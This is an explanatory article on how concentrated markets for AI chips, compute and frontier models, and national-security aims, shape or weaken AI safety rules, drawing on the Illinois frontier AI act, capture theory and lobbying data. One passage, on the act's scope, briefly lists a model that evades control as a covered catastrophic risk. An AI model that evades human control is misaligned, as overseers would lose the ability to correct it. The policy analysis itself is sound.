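# Market concentration and national-security incentives as constraints on AI safety regulation

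## What does it mean for markets or security aims to limit AI safety rules?

AI safety regulation consists of laws, agency rules and voluntary commitments that aim to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of it concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Training and running these models takes a great deal of compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. A few companies sell most of the chips, rent out most of the compute and build most of the leading models. Governments increasingly treat these companies as security assets.

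Market concentration and national-security aims can each change what a safety rule covers. Companies that a government relies on heavily can weaken rules they dislike, and a government that expects military or intelligence gains from AI may not want rules that would slow or reveal that work. Both can also help safety regulation. A regulator can watch a handful of firms more easily than hundreds, and fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks can lead reluctant officials to test models.

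### Kinds of guardrail

A guardrail is any binding or voluntary limit on how people build, test, release or use an AI system, meant to prevent serious harm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, contains several kinds. It is the first US law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a law firm's note to clients. The examples of disclosure, audits and incident reporting below come from the act's engrossed text, the version before final passage.

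- Disclosure: a developer must publish information about a model. In Illinois that means a public report, no later than the release date, on the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them.
- Testing before release: specialists look for dangerous abilities while the public still has no access, for instance by trying to get the model to plan a cyberattack.
- Audits: an outsider checks the developer's conduct. Large developers in Illinois must hire an auditor every year from 2028, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.
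- Incident reporting: the developer must tell the authorities when something goes wrong, in Illinois within 72 hours, or 24 if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Licensing: nobody may do a thing until an official permits it, as when a chip maker needs an export licence to sell advanced processors abroad. Illinois stops short of this. From 2027 a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety.
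- Liability: the developer pays for harm that its model causes. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would cut this back. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would owe nothing for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly.
- Limits on use: certain applications are off the table. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a request by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that the US Department of Defense not use the model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

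### The scope of a rule

Two laws that both require audits can otherwise have little in common, so it helps to examine each rule's scope. Scope has five dimensions: which developers, which risks and which uses the rule covers, whether it is binding, and whether outsiders can see it being applied.

The Illinois General Assembly used a compute threshold to decide which developers its rules cover. A model counts as frontier if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. Only developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must be audited. A start-up below that revenue could therefore train a frontier model and have to report incidents to the state, but not undergo an audit.

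The act covers a narrow set of extreme risks. It concerns a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, after a model has given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. It does not cover a biased hiring tool or thousands of small frauds. The act applies to models that a company uses only internally, but it exempts "lawful activity of the federal government".

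The rule is binding, with civil penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, though only the state's attorney general can sue. Developers must publish the audit report with redactions, but incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the public instead gets anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2029.

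A rule can do well on force and visibility and still let the company set the standard it must meet. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the Illinois auditors check whether developers complied with frameworks the developers wrote themselves. A vague framework is presumably easy to comply with.

### Four ways to limit a rule

Opponents can block a rule by keeping it from taking effect or by getting another law to displace it. The main American example is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would have displaced state AI laws for three years while setting up a federal framework.

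Market or security aims can also narrow a safety rule by changing one of the boundaries that define its scope. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with experts who described industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. An exemption leaves the boundaries in place but frees some party or activity within them from the rule. The Illinois liability bill would have worked partly like this, since it would have deemed a developer compliant if it agreed to be bound by EU safety requirements or entered into a qualifying agreement with a federal agency.

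The last way to limit a rule is to leave its text unchanged but not enforce it. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to the weights (the trained parameters) of certain advanced closed models. Chesterman notes that the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Anyone who compared only the wording of rules would miss this kind of change until the repeal.

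### Concentration, capture and structural power

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. It is hard to measure, and it does not guarantee political power, since a concentrated industry can still lose a legislative fight. However, the economist Luigi Zingales argues that a firm that dominates a market can afford to seek political influence and has large profits to defend with it, and that this influence then helps protect the firm's market position. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, applies his argument to AI.

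Regulatory capture is one form this can take. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as an industry deliberately steering its own regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests. Benefiting from a rule is not enough to show capture, because the benefit may be a coincidence or a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Wei and colleagues add that a policy failure is not capture if companies played no part in it. Capture can also produce strict rules, as in the classic version, where established firms favour requirements that keep newcomers out.

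Regulatory capture most resembles honest persuasion. Suppose engineers from a large AI company show a regulator that a proposed test flags harmless models, and the regulator drops the test. The company got its way and the rule improved. AI regulators need this sort of help, but needing it also exposes them to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and seek it from dominant technology companies with a stake in the answer. This can go wrong without anyone taking a bribe, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also points out.

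It helps if other people can see and contest the advice regulators receive. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations supplied more research and legal sources. This is some evidence against the idea that industry overwhelms regulators with technical material through public comments alone. It is weak evidence about private meetings, where researchers have much less to count.

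The difficult term in the definition is "public interest". Engstrom (2013) observes that alleging capture requires some conception of the public interest and a view of what policy would otherwise have been. Carpenter, writing in the online economics publication ProMarket, suggests that the purposes of statutes passed by Congress could serve as one yardstick. This is less useful when the dispute is over whether to have a statute at all, as it often is with frontier AI.

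People have long been overconfident about regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, because the railroads could make good use of it. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records what one interested observer predicted, not what the Commission did.

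Accusations of capture also tend to come from the groups that lost. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, used data on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and found that interest groups in the same rulemaking disagreed about whether it was captured, even when given a common definition. Groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say it was. When Pritzker signed the Illinois act, the Springfield Business Journal quoted the governor as calling many federal politicians "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". This may well be true, but it needs evidence about who steered which decision. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI amounted to capture, although many worried about the level of industry influence.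 Those interviews took place in early 2024, when there was still little AI regulation that could be captured.

Structural power, which is harder to see, is the influence a firm has because a government depends on its investment or products, even if the firm never lobbies. A finance minister who expects a data-centre builder to go elsewhere may drop a proposal before anyone has complained about it. The firm's influence therefore depends partly on what the minister believes, which may be wrong. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, treats the dependence as mutual. Large American banks were too big for the US government to let fail, but they also made most of their money in a market it regulates. On this view, structural power does not guarantee any particular result. AI companies plausibly have a good deal of it because, according to Chesterman, vast parts of the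 economy now depend on their success. They also depend on governments for market access and permission to export.

### Security reasons and security pretexts

A government has a national-security incentive when it expects military, intelligence or strategic gain from favouring AI capability, speed or secrecy. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) makes the general argument that states have an incentive to remove barriers that could make them miss opportunities to build national power. The best-known version is the race argument, that safety rules would let a rival state pull ahead. But the incentive can also lead to oversight. Chesterman reports that worries about cybersecurity led the Trump administration to provide for voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release, with a classified benchmarking process.

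A security pretext is a security reason that someone gives for a change they want for other reasons. Outsiders will often struggle to tell a pretext from a genuine security reason, because officials may be unable to explain the genuine one in public. But outsiders can still ask whether the remedy fits the danger. If published test results would teach attackers how to misuse a model, that justifies withholding the results but not cancelling the test. It is also suspicious if a ministry invokes secrecy to keep facts from an auditor while the company advertises those same facts.

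Legislators can make such claims easier to check. The Illinois General Assembly let developers redact published documents to protect national security, but required them to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as the security concern allows, keep the unredacted text for five years, and show it to the auditor.

### A test for attributing a change

Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges capture: an account of the public interest that others could refute, a shift in policy away from it, and deliberate industry action effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. That is a high bar, and they accept that it will miss some real cases. It also does not quite fit structural power, which can work with no lobbyist in the room, or security pressure that starts inside the government. A looser set of questions can handle all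 of these:

1. What rule was on the table?
2. Who opposed it, and with what argument?
3. What changed?
4. Would cost, legal doubt or ordinary disagreement explain the change as well?

Take an invented bill that starts out requiring audits of all large models and ends as voluntary cyber testing.

| | As introduced | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Everyone who trains a large model | Those who volunteer |
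| Risks | Biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | Cyberattack |
| Uses | Public release, internal use, government use | Public release |
| Force | Fines | None |
| Visibility | Published audit reports | Classified results |

Suppose the two largest developers, one of which was choosing a site for a data centre, objected that audits would leak trade secrets and delay releases, and the defence ministry objected that published findings would help hostile states. Suppose also that small developers could not afford auditors, a government lawyer doubted that the state could compel publication, and several scientists said that nobody yet knew how to audit for loss of control.

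The changes have different explanations. The ministry's argument explains some of the secrecy, but not hiding whether a model passed or failed. The scientists' doubts explain dropping loss of control but not biological weapons. The move from compulsory to voluntary testing is the suspicious change, because a classified test can still be compulsory. The lawyer was worried only about publication, and the small developers' costs would justify exempting only them. The remaining explanations are the large companies' opposition or a simple shortage of votes.

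Dated drafts and internal memos could help show whether structural power or ordinary disagreement explains the change from "must" to "may". If the word changed just after a minister met the data-centre company, and the minister's notes mention the site, there is real support for structural power. If it changed after a count showed the bill ten votes short, and the missing members had opposed AI regulation for years, there is real support for ordinary disagreement. Both explanations could be true. The table's two columns alone are not enough to attribute the change to any cause. The US arrangement that Chesterman describes is also voluntary and partly classified, but by that account officials reached it by adding scrutiny rather than by cutting down an audit bill.

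A narrower rule is not always worse, either. Legislators may choose a small scope deliberately. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act who defends covering only a "handful of companies" by arguing that not every developer needs the same regulation. In the findings of a frontier-model bill, the Illinois General Assembly acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and left those risks for later legislation. Even a rule narrowed by industry pressure can be worth having. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when it reduces the net benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. In the invented case, government testers with full access to a model might well find more than an auditor who checks whether a company kept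 promises it wrote for itself, although the developer with the most to hide could decline the test.

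## How concentrated are the markets for AI chips, computing power and models?

The argument that large companies can hold back AI safety rules depends partly on there being few of them. Customers have one possible supplier in some parts of the AI supply chain and half a dozen in others. The chain begins with the machines that print circuits on silicon. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, use these machines to produce processors for firms such as Nvidia. Memory makers supply the fast memory that each processor needs. Data-centre owners install the finished chips to use themselves or rent out, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train and run their models on these chips.

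### Measuring concentration

Economists often summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split evenly among *n* firms scores 10,000 divided by *n*, so a market scoring 3,000 is slightly less concentrated than one with three equal firms. The 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, a score between those for five and six equal firms. The agencies use this threshold to decide which mergers deserve suspicion, and a market can exceed it without anyone having broken the law.

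Because market shares are squared, a firm with 1% of the market adds only one point, so small firms hardly affect the result. The result depends heavily on how the market is defined and what is counted. The same firm can have quite different shares of revenue, units sold and installed computing power.

### Lithography machines

Chipmakers use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML is the world's only manufacturer of EUV machines, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

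Other firms sell an older type of machine that uses longer wavelengths. Even with those included, ASML held about 94% of the market in 2024, and the Japanese firms Canon and Nikon divided the rest, according to *ASML EUV Dominance & China's Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025), by the market research firm TrendForce. The figure is presumably a share of revenue. ASML's share of machines sold would be lower, since an EUV machine costs $100 million to $300 million and an older one $20 million to $50 million. The older machines are a partial substitute, since chipmakers can still use them for the 7-nanometre generation of chips, but TrendForce reports that costs and defects become increasingly hard to sustain beyond that.

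### Foundries, packaging and memory

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) earned 72.5% of worldwide foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9%, SMIC of China 5.4%, UMC of Taiwan 3.9% and GlobalFoundries of the United States 3.2%. Squaring these shares and adding about ten points for smaller foundries gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of roughly 5,350, of which TSMC contributes 5,256. The total is almost three times the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

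These figures cover chips for phones, cars and televisions as well as AI. TSMC's share of AI processors alone is probably higher, since orders for them kept its 3-nanometre and 5/4-nanometre production lines fully booked. Its share is lower if the market also includes chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected TSMC to reach 44% of that wider market in 2026. TSMC alone would still put the market above the threshold, because 44 squared is 1,936.

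TSMC has challengers in Intel and Samsung. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) points out that both companies had chips of the newest generation, 2-nanometre, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first 2-nanometre chip was due. But those were a laptop processor and a phone processor, which don't show that either company can make large AI processors in volume. Samsung's foundry share fell in the following quarter because its competitors grew faster.

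Advanced packaging, a step after fabrication, mounts the processor and its memory close together on a shared base. TSMC also does this, using a process called CoWoS, and Zeng put its capacity target at 125,000 wafers a month. Because that figure covers only one company's planned output, it is of little use for estimating TSMC's market share.

Only three companies have a measurable share of the market for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50%, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, apparently by revenue, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). (The total exceeds 100% because of rounding.) A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung only 15%, so the index has fallen from about 4,760 to about 3,900. The index doesn't show that Samsung more than doubled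 its share in a year, which looks like real competition, or that buyers still had three suppliers.

A fourth company, China's CXMT, could eventually join them. Its share of the market for ordinary working memory (DRAM) rose from 4% to 10% over the same year, but it does not appear in the high-bandwidth figures.

### AI chips

Sellers of accelerators, the processors that do most AI work, do not consistently disclose how many they ship, so the best public figures are estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Its *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and measures computing power in "H100-equivalents". A chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Most of the estimates have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two, and a chip's speed in practice can differ from its theoretical peak.

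Nvidia supplies more than 60% of total AI computing power by this kind of measure, and Google and Amazon supply most of the rest. Nvidia's share would be larger if the market included only chips that any company can buy. Google designed its AI chips, called TPUs, for its own data centres, and for years it was the only company to buy them directly. Epoch AI expected Google to start selling them to other companies, such as Anthropic, in 2026.

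Nvidia's four or five largest customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures that Epoch AI collected. Some of these customers design competing chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google already gets around three quarters of its computing power from its own TPUs. Nvidia's position is therefore less secure than its market share suggests, though the other large data-centre owners still rely mainly on its chips.

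### Data centres and cloud services

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, with about a quarter of the world total. If the other four had split their 46 percentage points evenly, the five would contribute about 1,150 to the index. An uneven split would raise that figure, but it could not reach 1,800 as long as Google remained the largest owner. Ownership of compute is therefore considerably less concentrated than chipmaking.

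Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns compute rather than who uses it, so chips that a developer rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's. The estimates also leave out chips smuggled into China, and they treat some data centres as belonging to one company when outside investors own part of them.

The market for cloud services, in which companies rent out computing power, looks similar. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's figures for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, followed by Alibaba and Oracle with 4% each and SpaceX with 3%. Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce had 2% each. These shares give an index of about 1,350, which is below the threshold.

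The three leaders' combined share rose from 61% to 63% over the two years to late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), but has since fallen back to 61%. The newcomers are growing very fast from a small base, although Synergy's chief analyst expects many to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

The cloud figures are an imperfect guide to AI because they cover all business spending on cloud infrastructure, including ordinary storage and websites, and leave out the compute that Google and Meta use for their own products. A start-up that needs tens of thousands of the newest chips next month presumably has fewer options than an index of 1,350 implies.

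### Frontier models

For models, the compute that each developer uses is a rough substitute for market share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
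| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

If these five firms were the whole market, its index would be about 2,200, compared with 2,000 for five equal firms. The true figure is lower because the list leaves out every Chinese developer and many smaller ones elsewhere. Compute also differs from sales. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even so, no firm in this table is clearly dominant. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute.

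The leading models are also close in capability. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). A business that dislikes one of these suppliers can switch to another without losing much capability, though it may have to rebuild some of its software.

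Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, add to the competition. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put them four months behind the best closed models as of June, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated in December that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity, one of the abilities that most worries safety regulators.

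This somewhat understates the top companies' lead, because they also have stronger models that they have not released. But a lag of a few months limits how much a closed developer can charge for anything except its newest model. It does less to reduce the market power of companies further up the supply chain, since anyone running a downloaded model at scale still needs chips or a cloud provider.

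Prices have also fallen steeply. Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell far faster than average, dropping 750-fold from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

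Prices could fall even without competition, because better chips and algorithms would lower a monopolist's costs too. But a monopolist would have less reason to pass on the savings, so the falling prices fit with the other signs of rivalry. These prices are for abilities that already exist, while staying at the frontier has become more expensive.

### Why so few firms compete

High fixed costs are the most obvious reason these markets are concentrated. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. TSMC planned $56 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 37% in a year, according to the news report *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom*. Samsung planned an estimated $40 billion. A company that already sells a lot can spread these costs over more chips than a newcomer can. The same is true of data centres, where the largest owners' capital spending has quadrupled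 since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

A rival would need more than money to catch up with ASML. An EUV machine produces its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. It has more than 100,000 components, and ASML makes only about 15% of them. The German optics firm Zeiss developed the lens modules exclusively for ASML, and in 2016 ASML bought 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary involved. TrendForce argues that experience is an even higher barrier. ASML improves each generation of machines using data on speed and alignment from those already running in its customers' factories. Chipmakers also lose output if they mix brands, because successive layers of a chip then line up less exactly. China has spent enormous sums on replacing foreign equipment but still makes almost none of its own advanced lithography machines.

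Shortages help firms that can commit early. In October 2026, ASML expected demand for its machines to exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028, and customers were keen to secure orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). Few start-ups can order equipment or chips four years ahead. But shortages can also help rivals, because customers turned away by the leading supplier have a reason to try the second-best one.

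Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than total supply. If frontier developers' share keeps rising, they will eventually be able to grow only as fast as chipmakers and data-centre builders increase supply. That would be hard to speed up much, because AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Smaller developers would then presumably have to bid against frontier developers for the remaining compute.

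Cloud companies have invested in the AI developers that rent computing power from them. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies had received significant equity, rights to a share of revenue, and some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on their partner's cloud services, so much of the money went back to the investor as sales.

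The staff thought this could harm competition in several ways. Other developers might find it harder to get computing power and skilled engineers, and the partnered developer might find it costlier to switch clouds. The cloud company could also learn sensitive technical and business information that its competitors could not get. The report did not conclude that any of the three partnerships had broken the law.

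The developers have since divided their business among several suppliers. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, which develops competing models. Having several suppliers gives a developer more bargaining power, but OpenAI and Anthropic still own very little of the hardware they use. The concentration index does not account for such ties, so it would count Anthropic and Google as independent competitors even though Google also invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

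### Concentrated and contested layers

| Layer | What the share measures | Largest firm | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | All makers | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| All lithography | Presumably revenue | ASML, 94% | About 8,850 |
| Foundries | Revenue | TSMC, 72.5% | About 5,350 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Apparently revenue | SK Hynix, 50% | About 3,900 |
| AI chips | Computing power | Nvidia, over 60% | At least 3,600 |
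| Ownership of AI compute | Installed computing power | Google, about 25% | At least 1,150 |
| Cloud services | Customer spending | Amazon, 26% | About 1,350 |
| Frontier models | Compute used by five developers | OpenAI, 28% of the five's total | Below 2,200 |

Every stage of the supply chain up to and including the finished chip is highly concentrated. In lithography and advanced fabrication, buyers have almost no alternative suppliers, and this is unlikely to change within a few years. The leaders in memory and AI chips face real challengers, and their positions could change considerably by 2028. Cloud services are moderately concentrated, with three large firms and a growing group of smaller ones.

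Frontier models are the most competitive layer, at least for anyone who will accept a model that is a few months old. They are also the layer that most AI safety laws regulate. The Illinois act, for instance, imposes duties on developers but not on foundries or chip designers. If influence over such laws came only from being irreplaceable, model developers on their own would have less of it than their suppliers. But Google is a leading model developer and cloud company that also designs AI chips, and some of the world's largest companies have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic.

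## How do large AI companies influence the rules that bind them?

Large AI companies lobby officials, pay for election advertising, fund research, and supply expertise and model access that regulators lack. They may also influence a government without trying to, if officials fear that a strict law would drive away investment. The amount companies spend on influence is much easier to find out than whether the spending works.

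### Why a few firms may lobby more than many

A weaker rule benefits every company it covers, including those that did not lobby for it, so each has a reason to let the others pay for the lobbying. An early draft of *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2021) compares lobbying to a public good, which companies tend to underprovide. A merger solves this problem for the two merging firms, since the new company keeps the gains they would have shared.

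Cowgill, Prat and Valletti's *Political Power and Market Power* (2024) contains a simple model of an industry in which the price is P = A + R − Q, where A is the size of the market, Q is the total quantity sold, and R is the effect of regulation on demand for the existing firms' products. A rule that keeps out competitors would raise R. If each unit costs 1 to make, a monopolist earns (A + R − 1)²/4 and each of two equal rivals earns (A + R − 1)²/9.

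Suppose lobbying would raise A + R − 1 from 6 to 12. The monopolist's profit would rise from 9 to 36, a gain of 27. Each of the two rivals' profits would rise from 4 to 16, a gain of 12, or 24 for the pair. A rival acting alone would pay at most 12 for a change worth 24 to the industry. Even if the two shared the cost perfectly, they would pay at most 24, compared with 27 for the monopolist, because competing firms would pass some of the gain on to customers.

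To test this, the economists matched mergers of US companies between 1999 and 2017 with records of federal lobbying and campaign contributions. They first compared companies' spending before and after a merger, controlling for slow-moving trends. They then used economy-wide merger waves, which affect some companies more than others. With both methods, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year after the average merger, about 15% to 35% of what the merging firms usually spent. The effect was larger when the companies were large or in the same industry. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and in some versions of the analysis this rise could not be distinguished from chance.

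Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that lobbying rose before the mergers, as it might have if the companies were only trying to get them approved. Their study is fairly good evidence that mergers increase lobbying. It is weaker evidence about AI, where high fixed costs explain much of the concentration, and it doesn't show that the extra lobbying changed any rules. Cowgill and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani that compared whole industries and found no strong relationship between economic concentration and the concentration of lobbying spending.

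### Lobbying

*Generative Influence*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), found that 3,570 people lobbied the US federal government on AI at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The count includes people who lobbied on data centres and self-driving vehicles, and someone who mentioned AI once among twenty other subjects counts as much as a specialist.

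Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbyist hires, but many of them weren't AI companies. More than 1,000 organisations lobbied on AI, and software and services companies employed only about 30% of the lobbyists. Some of the other organisations may want stricter rules for AI developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists media companies, lawyers and the healthcare industry among the established groups whose interests AI could threaten, and warns that groups other than the regulated companies could also steer a central AI regulator.

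Outside lobbying firms received a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). That figure is probably too high for lobbying on AI alone and too low for all lobbying that involves AI. Bloomberg Government's earlier count, in *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), included all the revenue from any filing that mentioned AI and left out companies' own lobbyists.

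Spending kept rising in 2026. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by a group that campaigns against money in politics, puts federal lobbying by 11 technology companies and their main trade associations at $41.8 million from January to June, up 10% on a year earlier. Its figures for the second quarter include these:

| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 |
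|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

These sums cover every subject a company lobbied on. Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency, according to *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology company.

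The specialist AI companies are growing faster from a smaller base. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between them in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. (POGO seems to count more broadly than Issue One. Its growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the three in the second quarter, while the table's figures add up to $4.4 million.)

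Large AI companies pay lobbyists to meet officials, supply arguments and propose wording. Issue One reports that Meta tried to add a clause giving the industry immunity from child-safety and privacy claims to a children's online safety bill. The White House has also appointed the heads of Meta and Nvidia to its advisory council on AI, along with Oracle's executive chairman and Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A seat gives an executive a chance to comment on a policy before most outsiders know it exists.

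Lobbying does not always succeed. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, and its lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department still imposed export controls on the company in June, and its models went offline.

### Expertise and access to models

To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, officials need access to it, preferably without its usual safeguards. They also need to know how the developer trained it and which tests would reveal the danger. The developer has most of this information and, unless the law requires disclosure, decides how much to share. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that fast innovation, gaps in regulators' knowledge and concentrated resources make AI especially prone to regulatory capture.

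Most of this influence happens in private, so in early 2024 Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts who were in a position to see it. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

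| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Persuading officials to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the underlying models |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings with legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding a university laboratory |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Paying for a candidate's campaign |

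Companies set the agenda most effectively before anyone has drafted a law. A company publishes its own safety policy, presents it to officials at a workshop and proposes a way to measure success. Officials who have nothing else to start from may adopt the company's approach and argue only about the details. Some companies also tell officials that regulation would help China win an AI race. One interviewee said that debating technical details with companies is like debating strategy with the military, which knows the statistics better and can always produce more.

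Companies can influence regulation more simply by withholding information. Interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. They also said that companies publicise selected examples of responsible behaviour, which can make regulation seem less necessary.

The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much it changed any rule. The sample wasn't random, and the list may have reminded people of channels they would not otherwise have mentioned. The study deliberately left out cases in which industry influence benefits the public. The low count for donations is out of date, because the first large AI super PAC launched more than a year after the interviews.

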